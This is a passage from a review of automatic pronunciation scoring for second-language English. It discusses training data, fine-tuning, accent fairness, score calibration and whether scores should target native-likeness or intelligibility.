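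A developer who chose models by their accuracy in recognising sounds would have picked the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues measured how often each model identified the right unit of sound in a frame, and the models with dictionary labels did better every time. Of the two models trained only on learner speech, for example, the one with dictionary labels was right 63.2% of the time and the other 61.6%. Speakers who share an L1 often make the same mistakes, so a label such as "Z" may be wrong for their recordings but consistent, and therefore easy to learn. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of model used slightly different sets of units.

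Riaz, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* that L2-ARCTIC's transcriptions use only about 40 English phones, so they can't record a sound that exists in the speaker's first language but not in English. Annotators have to label a sound halfway between S and Z as one or the other.

Training a network to detect smaller properties of a sound, such as voicing and where the tongue touches, reduces the need for labelled mistakes because the network can learn these properties from correctly pronounced speech alone. Shahin, Epps and Ahmed (2023), in *Phonological Level wav2vec2-based Mispronunciation Detection and Diagnosis Method*, trained a network to detect 35 such properties. If a learner said "soo" for "zoo", it could report that the first sound lacks voicing. On L2 English, the system had lower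 false rejection and false acceptance rates than a conventional phone recogniser for every property.

### Native speakers and other learners

Librispeech's clean test set is mostly speech that a scorer should pass. The learner-only model flagged phones there nearly six times as often as the native-only model, even with the linguists' labels. The half-and-half mixture with those labels flagged only 1.2 times as many as the native-only model, and its correlation with the experts on learners' speech was 0.035 lower than the learner-only model's. It looks like the best compromise. The same mixture with dictionary labels flagged over six times as many native phones, although half of its training speech was native, and the reason isn't clear from the experiment.

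Accent may not be the only reason for the extra flags. The test recordings come from the same audiobook project as the native training speech, so the native-only model also had the advantage of being trained on similar microphones and a similar reading style. All the models used the same cut-off, though their scores may not have been on quite the same scale.

Every learner in the experiment, in training and testing, spoke Mandarin as a first language. The results show that a model scores a group better after training on that group's speech, but not whether a Spanish speaker would gain or lose from the Mandarin speakers' recordings. Shi and colleagues also didn't compare equally good speakers from different groups, so they didn't measure score bias. The correlation could rise from 0.373 to 0.512 even if the model still marked every learner too low.

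Other evidence suggests that some of the benefit carries over to speakers of other first languages. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acoustic Sparsity and Linguistic Bias*, trained an error detector on L2-ARCTIC, which has no Japanese speakers, and tested it on Japanese speakers' English. It caught 71% of the errors, and 87% of the errors it flagged were real. After further training on less than an hour of Japanese speakers' English, both figures were 89%. There was no detector trained on native speech for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the first result came from the other learners' speech.

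### Adapting a Librispeech model with a few hours of marked errors

Developers rarely have 1,450 hours of labelled learner speech, so they more often train a model on Librispeech and then fine-tune it (continue its training) on a small corpus with marked errors. *Beyond Native Norms* tested this approach with L2-ARCTIC. Its detector takes a recording and the expected phones, and estimates the probability that the speaker mispronounced each phone.

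Librispeech has no marked errors, so the researchers created some by changing the expected phones. For a recording of "ship", they might change the expected vowel to the one in "shop" and train the detector to treat the speaker's vowel as an error. They then fine-tuned the detector on L2-ARCTIC, using either more of these synthetic errors or the annotators' marks. The table shows each version's AUC and how many real errors it caught when half of its flags were correct.

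| Training | Errors caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Librispeech only | 17% | 0.72 |
| Librispeech, then L2-ARCTIC with synthetic errors | 27% | 0.76 |
| Librispeech, then L2-ARCTIC with annotators' marks | 58% | 0.85 |

At this setting, the detector trained only on native speech was far too lenient. Adding learners' recordings without marking their mistakes helped a little, but most of the gain came from the annotators' marks.

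The researchers updated only the part of the network that handles the expected phones, and left the part that handles the sound unchanged. With the annotators' marks, updating the whole network gave nearly the same result, catching 60% of errors with an AUC of 0.84. So the marks probably taught the detector something besides how learners sound. It may have learned, for example, that Z is often wrong in this corpus, and the study lists this kind of knowledge as a possible factor. A detector that relied on it would catch more errors, but would also be more likely to flag a learner who says Z well.

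The same team of annotators marked the training and test recordings, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning their marking habits. They compared learners with standard American English, so the result is weak evidence for the study's argument that scoring should follow the judgements of the listeners a learner will meet.

Sancinetti, Vidal and colleagues (2021), in *A Transfer Learning Approach for Pronunciation Scoring*, made a simpler change to a Librispeech model. They used EpaDB, a corpus of 3,200 English utterances from 50 Spanish speakers in Argentina, with each phone marked right or wrong. The original network's last layer had 6,024 outputs, whose probabilities had to add up to 1. They replaced it with one output for each of 39 phones, giving the probability that the speaker said that phone correctly. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a sound that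 resembles no English phone can get a low value for all of them. They trained the new layer and the one before it on 30 speakers and tested the result on the other 20.

They judged the systems by a cost that counts false rejections fully and false acceptances at half weight, since needless corrections frustrate learners:

cost = 0.5 × false acceptance rate + false rejection rate

Ordinary GOP from the same Librispeech model accepted 64% of the mispronounced phones and flagged 12% of the correct ones. The retrained network accepted 43% and flagged 13%, which lowered the combined error measure by about a fifth. The first sound of "the" and the vowel of "zoo" improved most. Sancinetti and colleagues suspect that the original model was too permissive about such sounds. A few phones got worse, perhaps because the network overfit to the 30 training speakers.

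### Who gains from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can lower the average error rate for learners while raising it for some of them. In *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR*, researchers fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on 28 hours of learners' English from Speak & Improve, a collection from the University of Cambridge and its partners. The average WER fell from 10.2% to 9.2%, but for learners at level A2, the lowest in the collection, it rose by about a fifth. These learners contributed only 2.7% of the transcribed words, so their speech had little influence on the training. Many of the new errors were words that nobody had said. In one set of A2 recordings, 224 of the 295 words the model inserted were "and".

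The researchers then trained the model to predict each speaker's proficiency level as well as the words. They also hid short stretches of the A2 recordings during training, which gave the model more varied examples of weak learners' speech. These changes lowered the average WER to 7.2%, and the A2 learners' WER was about six percentage points lower than after plain fine-tuning.

Accent groups can lose out in the same way. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average error over all recordings, so the accents with the most recordings count the most. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, tried three alternatives on 26 accents from a corpus of 40 hours of English conversation:

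- Group-DRO minimises the error for whichever accent has the highest one.
- Spectral decoupling penalises large logits, which makes the model less overconfident.
- Invariant risk minimisation looks for features of the sound that predict the words equally well in different conditions.

They also combined all three with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the average WER across accents, with the percentage-point gap between the best and worst accents in brackets.

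| | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 58.3% (114.0) | 26.7% (30.1) | 24.1% (30.8) |
| Whisper medium | 61.1% (92.6) | 31.8% (47.6) | 28.2% (35.3) |
| Whisper base | 65.5% (103.6) | 38.7% (47.9) | 33.7% (59.8) |
| SeamlessM4T large | 65.3% (52.7) | 29.4% (43.3) | 27.1% (37.6) |

Ordinary fine-tuning brought most of the improvement. The combined method lowered the average error further for all seven models tested, but it widened the gap between accents for four of the five sizes of Whisper. It narrowed the gap for Whisper medium and for both sizes of SeamlessM4T, a multilingual model from Meta. Used alone, Group-DRO, which aims to help the accent a model recognizes worst, left Whisper large with a gap of 37.6 points, wider than after ordinary fine-tuning.

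With 26 accents in 40 hours of speech, chance also widens the gap between the accents recognized best and worst. Swain and colleagues measured only transcription errors. Smaller gaps in word error rate would help a grader that works from transcripts, but they don't show that pronunciation scores would become fairer.

### When better recognition means worse scoring

A speech recogniser should adapt to accents or ignore them, but Shi and colleagues point out that a scorer has to balance recognising learners' speech against judging it objectively.

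Domain adversarial training is a direct way to make a recogniser ignore accents. A side branch of the network learns to identify the speaker's accent, while training adjusts the rest of the network to make the branch fail. *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition* (2018) used 360 hours of transcribed standard speech and 100 hours of untranscribed speech in each accent. Recognition improved for all the accents.

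The same training would be risky for a scorer. A Mandarin speaker's accent may include vowels that teachers accept and an S for Z that they don't. Because both help the branch identify her, a network that hides the vowels from the branch will tend to hide the S too.

Geng and colleagues measured a related conflict in L2-ARCTIC. They connected an acoustic model to a large language model and trained the combination to transcribe the phones learners had spoken. A second version also received the expected phones.

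| | Without the expected phones | With the expected phones |
|---|---|---|
| Phone error rate | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Correct phones flagged | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| Errors missed | 40.9% | 71.2% |

The second version is better at recognising phones and gives fewer false alarms, but it misses far more errors. It probably relies on copying the text. Annotators marked about 14% of the phones in the test set as wrong, so a program that ignored the audio and output the expected phones would have an error rate of roughly 14% without catching any mistakes.

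Geng and colleagues also varied how much their own detector relied on the sound and how much on a model of likely phone sequences. It recognised phones best when the two had about equal weight, but its error detection kept improving as the sound got more weight. Their best detector caught 67% of errors, and 77% of its flags were right. However, it inserted so many extra phones that its phone error rate was 46.5%. A developer choosing by recognition accuracy would have rejected it. Husain and colleagues note that companies that buy a commercial recogniser can't adjust this balance.

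Training a recogniser on exact transcripts of learners' speech can help it preserve their mistakes, even if its overall error rate is higher. The model that Michot and colleagues trained on Swiss pupils' English had a word error rate of 30%, against 25% for Whisper large, but it lost or changed 38% of the words marked as mistakes, against 47% for Whisper large. When pupils said "have" for "has", it wrote "has" 1.5% of the time, compared with 23% for Whisper large.

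The improvement didn't extend to the pronunciation mistakes among the most common errors. When a transcriber had written "de" for "the", the new model wrote "the" in 95% of cases, compared with 87% for Whisper large. The transcribers may have spelled most such pronunciations "the", and the model would have learned to do the same. If so, this is the dictionary-label problem again, and the model would suit a grammar tutor better than a pronunciation tutor.

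A developer can give the network the speaker's accent as an extra input instead of hiding it. Fan Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Towards Robust Mispronunciation Detection and Diagnosis for L2 English Learners*, which criticises the usual practice of training one model on all accents pooled together. Their detector's F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, rose from 47.0 to 50.1 on L2-ARCTIC. It was also 50.1 when the network had to infer the accent. Conventional GOP scored 48.5 on the same test, which had only six speakers, so the gain is small and uncertain. *L1-aware Multilingual Mispronunciation Detection Framework* (2023) extends the idea to several target languages and reports better results on unseen data than models trained on one language.

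A detector that knows the learner's first language can apply different standards to different groups. This may be useful for practice, since Spanish and Korean speakers need to work on different sounds. But in a test, two candidates could make the same sound and get different marks. When Loukina and colleagues used a separate scoring model for each first language, the scores of people with the same human mark depended more on their first language than they did with one model for everyone.

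## Correcting the scores of a model that is not retrained

Developers who have no marked recordings of learners, or who pay for another company's model, usually can't retrain the model. They can still change the steps that turn its output into scores and flags, which takes a new formula and at most a small set of human marks. Score calibration, for example, adjusts scores or cut-offs so that a given score means the same thing for different speech sounds or groups of speakers.

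### A cut-off for each group

Suppose an app flags every phone that scores below −1.0. The correct phones of group A, whose accent is close to the training speech, score −0.3 on average. Those of group B score −0.7, although listeners accept them just as readily. Group B's wrong phones score −1.2 on average. In all three cases the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. (The figures are invented.)

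With this cut-off, the app falsely rejects 1% of group A's correct phones and 16% of group B's. The developer can lower the cut-off for group B only. The last two columns of the table are calculated for a hypothetical 1,000 phones from group B, of which 120 are wrong.

| Cut-off for group B | False rejection | False acceptance | Correct phones flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 16% | 25% | 140 | 90 |
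| −1.2 | 5% | 50% | 42 | 60 |
| −1.4 | 1% | 75% | 9 | 30 |

At a cut-off of −1.4, both groups have a false rejection rate of 1%, but false acceptance in group B has risen from 25% to 75%. Adding 0.4 to every score in group B instead would have the same effect. Neither change improves the separation between group B's correct and wrong phones. In group B, a randomly chosen wrong phone scores lower than a randomly chosen correct one 88% of the time, wherever the cut-off is. If group A's wrong phones also average −1.2, the figure for group A is 98%, so no cut-off can give group B both of group A's error rates.

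The lower cut-off may still be the better choice. With it, the app makes 99 mistakes per 1,000 phones instead of 170, and more than three-quarters of its flags are right, compared with 39% before. But the error measure that Sancinetti and colleagues used, the false rejection rate plus half the false acceptance rate, rises from 0.29 to 0.38. It can rise while total mistakes fall because it uses the error rates within correct and wrong phones separately, and correct phones greatly outnumber wrong ones.

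The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes this kind of adjustment as a way to equalise error rates across groups with any pre-trained system. A new cut-off solves the problem if an accent only shifts the scores, but it can't restore the gap between the scores of correct and wrong phones if the accent also narrows it, as in group B.

The best evidence that an accent can mainly shift scores comes from speaker verification, where software decides whether two recordings are of the same person. *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (Estevez and Ferrer, 2022) tested such systems on the English of 159 men of nine nationalities. The systems separated same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs about as well for rare accents as for common ones. But the scores were badly off for French, Italian, Spanish and Indian accents, so a cut-off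 that suited American speakers let through many more impostors with those accents.

Estevez and Ferrer kept the main network unchanged and retrained only the last stage, giving each nationality equal weight. This removed nearly all of the calibration error. However, when they left Indian speakers out of the retraining, the correction did not help them, so this kind of correction may not work for accents missing from its data. Pronunciation scoring may also be harder to correct, because an accent changes the sounds being scored.

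### A cut-off for each phone

The same score can also mean different things for different phones. This may be why one of the logit scores Parikh and colleagues tested flagged the vowel of "bird" too often and Z too rarely.

Kanters, Cucchiarini and Strik (2009), in *The goodness of pronunciation algorithm*, tuned GOP cut-offs without learner speech marked for errors. They listed the errors that foreigners often make in Dutch, created artificial versions of them in recordings of native speakers, and used these recordings to choose the cut-offs. The artificial errors resemble learners' errors, but the correct phones still come from native speakers. In the example, the resulting cut-off would suit group A, but group B would still have its false rejections.

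According to *A Survey of Automated Presentation Coaching* (2026), developers set cut-offs separately for each L1 using small sets of rated speech. They commonly choose the point where the false rejection and false acceptance rates are equal. For group B, that point is −0.95, where both rates are 20%. If group A's wrong phones average −1.2, its point is −0.75, where both rates are 7%. Each group then has the best balance possible with its own scores, but group B's false rejection rate is about three times group A's and higher than it was with the shared cut-off.

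Small sets also make the cut-offs unreliable. A developer needs 234 cut-offs to cover 39 phones and six L1s, and L2-ARCTIC would supply only about 60 substituted phones for each, from four speakers. If the developer estimates group B's average from four speakers whose own averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error is about 0.2, so a cut-off that should be −1.4 could easily end up at −1.2 or −1.6. At −1.6, the app would pass 91% of group B's errors.

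Many studies avoid the problem by never choosing a cut-off. Cao and colleagues used AUC partly because it let them test on all their data instead of setting some aside for tuning. They calculated AUC for each phone and averaged the results, so a method could have a high AUC for every phone and still need a different cut-off for each one.

### A prior for the expected pronunciation

A program can also assume that learners usually say the right sound, and require stronger evidence before it flags one. Korzekwa (2022), in *Automated detection of pronunciation errors in non-native English speech employing deep learning*, includes a 2020 experiment on this by a team at Amazon. Their method has four steps:

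1. Compute the ordinary GOP score of each phone in a word.
2. For each phone with a low score, take the phone that the model found most likely instead, and list every version of the word with and without these replacements. Two weak phones in "dinosaur" give four versions.
3. Align each version with the recording and compute how well the whole word fits.
4. Multiply the fit of the expected version by a factor f, choose the version with the best result, and flag any phones that differ from the expected ones.

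One recording of "assess" shows why the factor is useful. The model matched the recording slightly better to a version that starts with F than to the correct word, although hardly any learner would pronounce it that way. A modest preference for the expected version removes this false alarm.

The team tested the method on 767 recordings of single words by 23 speakers, 21 of them Polish, with an acoustic model trained on Fisher. At settings where 80% of the flags were correct, ordinary GOP caught 3.5% of the errors, the four-step method without the factor caught 3.3%, and the method with the factor caught 21.4%. At settings where 70% of the flags were correct, the figures were 22.6%, 30.4% and 31.8%. The team seems to have chosen the settings on the same recordings, and the factor gave their method one more setting to tune, so some of the gain may not hold for other speakers. But the factor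 can help more than lowering the cut-off would, because it adds information about the fit of the whole word. It can raise the score of a phone that scored low only because the aligner misplaced a boundary.

A factor is the same for all speakers, but its effects differ by accent. In the earlier two-vowel example, with a factor of 5, the program would flag "ship" only if the "sheep" vowel fit more than five times as well.

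| | No factor | Factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers flagged | 16% | 4% |
| Learners whose vowel is nearer "sheep" flagged | 42% | 16% |
| Speakers who really say "sheep" caught | 84% | 58% |

The gap between native speakers and learners shrinks from 26 percentage points to 12. But learners are now four times as likely as native speakers to be flagged, up from 2.6 times, and the program misses many more real errors.

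Some methods use a more detailed prior, built from the mistakes that learners often make. *Using Non-Native Error Patterns to Improve Pronunciation Verification*, by van Doremalen, Cucchiarini and Strik, used frequent errors to weight GOP. With enough training material, the weighted score separated correct from incorrect Dutch vowels much better than plain GOP. Parikh and colleagues sped up boundary-free scoring with a list of likely substitutions, which is an extreme case of such a prior because it gives every mistake not on the list a probability of zero. On speechocean762, the list lowered their best method's correlation with the experts' phone marks from 0.50 to 0.48.

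### Accurate probabilities on matched speech

If a model's probabilities were inaccurate even for native speakers, a general correction might help everyone. In *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition*, van Leeuwen and van Doremalen (2016) checked this by training a neural network on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud and testing it on 18 other speakers from the same collection. They measured the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct phone, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

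The result depended on how the frames of a phone were combined. Adding the frames' log likelihoods, as speech recognisers normally do, gave the correct phone a typical probability of only 0.34 on the first test set. Averaging them gave 0.77. Neighbouring frames of one phone contain nearly the same sound, so adding them counts the same evidence several times and makes the model overconfident. GOP already averages over frames.

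They then tried to improve the result with a correction:

corrected log likelihood of phone p = α × log likelihood of p + β(p)

Here α is one number for all phones and β(p) is a separate offset for each phone. Estimating these numbers on one test set and applying them to the other raised the typical probability on the first set only from 0.77 to 0.78. The averaged scores therefore needed little correction, at least on speech like the training data.

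Van Leeuwen and van Doremalen warned that so many offsets might need to be constrained to make the correction robust. The two test sets were also very similar, and they left open how much of such a calibration would carry over to a different domain. Learners' speech is one such domain. The study suggests that much of a pronunciation scorer's error comes from the mismatch between the learner and the training speakers, which corrections estimated on native speech can't measure.

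Calibrating on learners' speech can help a little. *Light-weight Pronunciation Assessment via Discrete Speech Token Surprisal* (2026) tested a scorer trained on speechocean762 on L2-ARCTIC. Its correlation with the reference pronunciation scores rose from 0.526 to 0.557 after a light calibration on L2-ARCTIC. Adding a constant to every score would not have changed the correlation, so the calibration must have changed some recordings' scores relative to others.

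### Scores from raw logits

Other corrections skip the softmax step and use the logits directly. In the earlier example, logits of 8, 5 and 3 gave the first phone the same probability as logits of 2, −1 and −3, but its raw logit is 8 in one case and 2 in the other. A score based on the margin over the best rival still can't distinguish them, because the margin is 3 in both cases. But adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training on those probabilities doesn't force a network to give unfamiliar sounds low logits, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

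*Speech Intelligibility Assessment of Dysarthric Speech by using Goodness of Pronunciation* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared several formulas by correlating their scores with ratings of how severely dysarthria affected the intelligibility of English, Korean and Tamil speakers. The correlations for the average logit were 0.216 in English, 0.544 in Korean and 0.579 in Tamil, against 0.205, 0.524 and 0.468 for the best conventional formula in each language.

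They also tried two standard corrections on the logits. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, which makes the probabilities less extreme. It made no difference for this score, because their measure depends only on the order of the scores, which the scaling doesn't change. Prior normalisation subtracts log P(p), so that a phone doesn't score higher just because it is common in the training data. It changed the correlations by 0.0002 at most.

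Parikh and colleagues tested logits on learners. They compared the conventional posterior score with four alternatives:

- **Maximum logit:** the highest logit of the expected phone in any of its frames.
- **Logit margin:** its average lead over the strongest rival in each frame.
- **Logit variance:** how much its logit changes from frame to frame.
- **Combined:** a weighted sum of the logit margin and the conventional score.

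The Dutch pupils' errors were artificial, as in the same team's work on boundary-free scoring. The Mandarin speakers are those in speechocean762.

| | Dutch: flags that were right | Dutch: errors caught | Mandarin: flags that were right | Mandarin: errors caught | Mandarin: correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 18% | 93% | 33% | 47% | 0.295 |
| Maximum logit | 19% | 92% | 26% | 57% | 0.456 |
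| Logit margin | 35% | 52% | 9% | 67% | 0.191 |
| Logit variance | 15% | 88% | 20% | 62% | 0.357 |
| Combined | 30% | 56% | 14% | 64% | 0.319 |

The logit margin did best on the Dutch pupils by the researchers' overall measure of classification, and worst on the Mandarin speakers. The artificial errors may explain part of this, because they usually left the phone the pupil said as a clear rival, while real mistakes often fall between two phones. The two groups also differ in age and L1, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. But a developer who chose a formula using one group could get a poor scorer for the other. Neither study compared the scores of equally good speakers from different groups, so there is no evidence yet that logits reduce score bias.

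### Distance from a reference group

A program can also report how unusual a score is within a reference group:

adjusted score = (score − group's average for that phone) / group's standard deviation for that phone

Normalizing a phone's score against native speakers' scores for the same phone amounts to setting a separate cut-off for each phone. Normalizing against speakers of the learner's own L1 also removes the shift in scores that their accent causes.

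The adjusted score depends heavily on which recordings are in the reference. Suppose group B's accepted Zs score −0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a learner who says S instead of Z scores −1.2. Against the accepted Zs, her adjusted score is −1.67. But if the reference includes every attempt at Z, and half of them were really S, the average falls to −0.95 and the standard deviation rises to 0.39. Her adjusted score is then only −0.64, because the reference now includes the common mistake. Avoiding this requires human marks for each L1, which most developers lack.

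Some researchers compare the sounds themselves instead of their scores. Choi and colleagues do this with a likelihood score that treats unusual speech as lying outside the training data. The method needs only 512 examples per phone, and the choice of features matters more than the number of examples. On speechocean762, the correlation with human scores was 0.54 with features from a large pre-trained network and 0.13 with conventional measurements of the sound's spectrum. They used better-pronounced learner speech as the reference, which resembles the accepted Zs in the example, but the method showed no clear gain over conventional scores for learners.

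A reference set of native speech can be small. In *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis*, distances from a reference built from four hours of speech by only 20 native speakers correlated with proficiency at −0.48, compared with −0.56 for four hours by 630 Librispeech readers. Moving the phone boundaries at random, typically by about 40 milliseconds, weakened the −0.56 correlation only to −0.54, so the method tolerates poor alignment better than a score for a single phone does. However, because the reference speakers were all native, the method still counts an accepted accent as distance.

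### A second model for the first language

A second model can supply information that the first lacks. *Investigating the role of L1 in automatic pronunciation evaluation of L2 speech* (Tu, Grabek and colleagues, 2018) scored each speaker with two acoustic models, an English one trained on Librispeech and one trained on the speaker's L1. The English model gave an ordinary GOP score. For each English phone, the L1 model found the most likely L1 phone and gave a confidence score for that match. The confidence is high if, for example, a Spanish speaker's vowel in "ship" closely matches a Spanish vowel.

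Thirteen American listeners rated the accents of 30 speakers of each L1 from 1 (none or negligible) to 4 (very strong). Tu and colleagues then trained a simple formula for each L1 to predict the ratings, always testing it on a speaker left out of its training.

| | Speakers | English model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 30 | 0.707 | 0.727 |
| Spanish | 30 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| German | 18 | 0.751 | 0.833 |
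| French | 22 | 0.371 | 0.556 |

The correlation with the listeners' ratings rose for all four languages. But with 30 speakers, a correlation of 0.73 has a margin of error from about 0.50 to 0.86, so the small gain for Mandarin could be due to chance. For German and French, Tu and colleagues dropped some speakers because too few had strong accents. With all 30 speakers, the German correlation rose only from 0.08 to 0.14 and the French one from 0.25 to 0.41.

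The gains are also limited evidence of fairer scoring. The listeners judged accentedness, so the second model helped the system detect a foreign accent. A system that scored speech this way would penalize accents more accurately, even those that never cause a misunderstanding.

### The first language as an input

Tu and colleagues' method and a separate cut-off for group B both require knowing the speaker's L1. One reason to use the L1 is that the same score can mean different things in different groups. Suppose 12% of the phones in both groups are wrong, and group A's wrong phones also average −1.2. Of the phones that score exactly −1.2, about 65% are correct in group B, but only 8% in group A. A shared cut-off ignores this difference, which puts group B at a disadvantage.

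The main objection is that L1 can also enter a score as evidence about ability. When Loukina and colleagues trained a separate scoring model for each L1, German speakers' standardised advantage over their human marks rose from 0.08 to 0.35. Each model pulls its predictions towards the average of its L1 group, so a speaker's score depends partly on how well others with the same L1 speak. If the models weight the answer and the group average equally, a German and a Japanese speaker who give identical answers end up about half a point apart on the four-point scale, because the German average is 1.06 points higher.

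Adjusting for how a model mismeasures an accent is easier to defend than this, but the two are hard to tell apart without independent human marks. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* found a consistent offset linked to writers' first language in automated scores of written English. According to the paper, calibration could in principle correct such an offset, but only once it is shown to reflect bias and not a real difference in proficiency.

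The label is also crude. Loukina and colleagues' records didn't distinguish varieties of a language, so speakers from Madrid and Lima were both "Spanish". Estevez and Ferrer had to discard speakers from non-English-speaking countries who sounded almost native. With group B's lower cut-off, the app would accept errors from such a person that it would flag for anyone else. A test candidate could also claim a different L1 to get the more lenient cut-off.

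A system can instead infer the accent from the recording. The best method in Estevez and Ferrer's study adjusted its scores this way, and *L1-aware Multilingual Mispronunciation Detection Framework* uses a helper network to capture the speaker's L1 background. Nobody then has to declare an L1, but it becomes harder to explain why two candidates get different marks for the same sound.

Using the L1 is easier to justify in a practice app, where it can help set how sure the program must be before it corrects someone, and the user can turn it off. A test provider can use the L1 to audit a scorer without using it to mark anyone. If the audit shows that group B's accepted phones score too low, the provider can lower the cut-off for everybody. With a shared cut-off of −1.4, neither group has more than 1% of its correct phones rejected, but the test then passes 75% of the wrong phones in group A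 as well.

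## Native-likeness, intelligibility and human ratings as the target

Lowering a cut-off for an accent makes a score fairer only if the accent shouldn't count against the speaker, which depends on what the score should measure. Suppose the learner at the zoo says "The soo opens at nine", with S for Z and a slightly unusual vowel in "nine". Her Mandarin-speaking colleagues hear "soo" every day and follow her easily. A stranger hesitates at "soo", but nobody has trouble with "nine". The table shows how the two sounds would score under three possible targets.

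| Target of the score | "soo" for "zoo" | Unusual vowel in "nine" |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to native speech | loses marks | loses marks |
| Intelligibility to a broad audience | loses marks | no loss |
| Norm of people who know the accent | no loss | no loss |

A program that marks her down for the vowel is accurate by the first standard and biased by the other two.

### Closeness to native speech

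Native speech is the most convenient standard because developers can record it once and apply it to everyone, without paying a panel of listeners. Some learners also want to sound native. Piccardo (2016), in *Phonological Scale Revision Process Report*, notes that many adult immigrants take special courses to neutralise their accents, because people can be intolerant of non-standard speakers however intelligible they are. An accentedness score is useful to someone on such a course. But Piccardo thinks high-stakes exams should accept accents. An exam that marks down an accent because employers dislike it adds to the discrimination.

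There are also many native accents, which people often overlook when they expect L2 speakers to imitate one of them (Lopez Saenz, 2023, *A Model for the Assessor Bias in Second Language Pronunciation Assessment*, doctoral thesis, University of Sheffield).

The main objection to using native-likeness as the target is that a strong accent often doesn't stop listeners from understanding the speaker. Munro and Derwing (2020) revisited their 1995 experiment, in which ten Mandarin speakers studying at a Canadian university described a cartoon story. Eighteen native English speakers listened to short excerpts, wrote down every word they heard and rated how easy each excerpt was to understand. Four days later they rated the accents. They transcribed the Mandarin speakers' excerpts perfectly 53% of the time. All 18 listeners transcribed the same five excerpts perfectly, but none of them rated any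 of those five as free of a foreign accent.

Munro and Derwing also counted two kinds of pronunciation error. In a phonemic error, the speaker drops a sound, adds one, or replaces one with another English sound, as in "soo". In a phonetic error, the sound is recognisable but not native-like, as in "nine". The table shows, for each measure, how many of the 18 listeners gave responses that correlated significantly with it.

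| | Accent rating | Ease of understanding | Words transcribed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemic errors | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Phonetic errors | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Unusual intonation | 16 | 15 | 4 |

Phonetic errors made speech sound foreign but had little apparent effect on understanding. Goodness of Pronunciation (GOP) scores can fall whether or not an error affects understanding, so a program that uses them may correct learners for errors that don't make them harder to understand.

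The experiment can't show that phonetic errors never matter. Each listener's correlations were based on 29 excerpts, so any correlation weaker than about 0.37 would have counted as no link. The speakers were also proficient, and a strong accent may cause more trouble when the grammar is weak too. Munro and Derwing warn that some features of an accent do reduce intelligibility. But *The Evolution of Pronunciation Teaching and Research* (Levis, Derwing and Munro, 2022) includes a replication with learners of Spanish, in which accentedness was again only loosely related to the other two measures.

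### Intelligible to whom?

The best argument for intelligibility is that most people learn a language to be understood. The Council of Europe adopted this aim when it rewrote the pronunciation scale of its Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which defines the levels A1 to C2. Piccardo's *The CEFR Companion Volume (CEFR/CV) with Old and New Descriptors* shows that the 2001 scale allowed an occasional foreign accent at B1 but expected "a clear, natural, pronunciation and intonation" at B2. The Council's *The CEFR Illustrative Descriptor Scales* calls the step from B1 to B2 unrealistic and criticises the focus on accent in language teaching. According to the Council's *Phonological competence*, the old scale gave the impression that progress meant sounding increasingly like a native speaker.

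The new scale covers overall control, individual sounds and prosody. At B2, the speaker's other languages may influence the accent, but with "little or no effect on intelligibility". Even at C2, learners may keep accent features that don't affect understanding. However, the part on individual sounds still requires C2 speakers to produce virtually all of them clearly and precisely, so a program that scores single phones remains relevant at that level. The scale also merges intelligibility and comprehensibility, because Piccardo's team thought the distinction might confuse teachers.

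The scale's lower levels depend on who is listening. At A1, people used to speakers of the learner's language group can understand a few learned phrases with some effort. At A2, systematic mispronunciations do not hinder understanding if the listener tries to adjust to them. A test that used only listeners unfamiliar with the accent could therefore place learners below the level whose description they meet.

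Even a single accented consonant can affect intelligibility differently for different listeners. *Foreign accent strength and intelligibility at the segmental level* reports an experiment in which English, Spanish and Czech listeners identified English words, some of which began with a Spanish-accented consonant. The accent reduced intelligibility least for the Spanish listeners, more for the English ones and most for the Czechs. One bilingual speaker recorded all the words, so the size of these differences may not be the same for other voices.

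Intelligibility depends on who is listening, which makes "a broad audience" hard to define. In an invented example, Spanish listeners understand 95% of a Spanish-accented learner's words, English listeners 85% and Czech listeners 70%. For a Czech-accented learner, the Spanish and Czech figures are reversed. A panel of English listeners would give both learners the same score, but a panel with two Spanish listeners for every Czech listener would give the Spanish-accented learner 87% and the Czech-accented learner 78%. A test provider that aims for intelligibility has to choose a mix of listeners and publish it, or score differences caused by the panel will look like differences in ability.

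A scorer that targets intelligibility also has to give more weight to the sounds that matter most. A study by Veronika Thir, included by Levis and colleagues, examined a proposal that the vowel of "nurse" is essential for international intelligibility. Her results cast doubt on that and suggest that the difference between the vowels of "trap" and "dress" matters more. An average of GOP scores that weights every phone equally ignores such differences.

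### The norm of a target population

*Beyond Native Norms* proposes judging learners against the accented speech of the "target population", with intelligibility to that population as the main criterion. Its best argument is that listeners adapt. In one experiment it cites, native listeners at first processed heavily accented English more slowly but recovered within about a minute. In another, people who had heard several speakers with the same accent better understood new speakers with that accent. Teachers adjust too, and the paper suggests that a teacher of Chinese high-school pupils might accept a common substitution that a teacher of trainee interpreters would correct.

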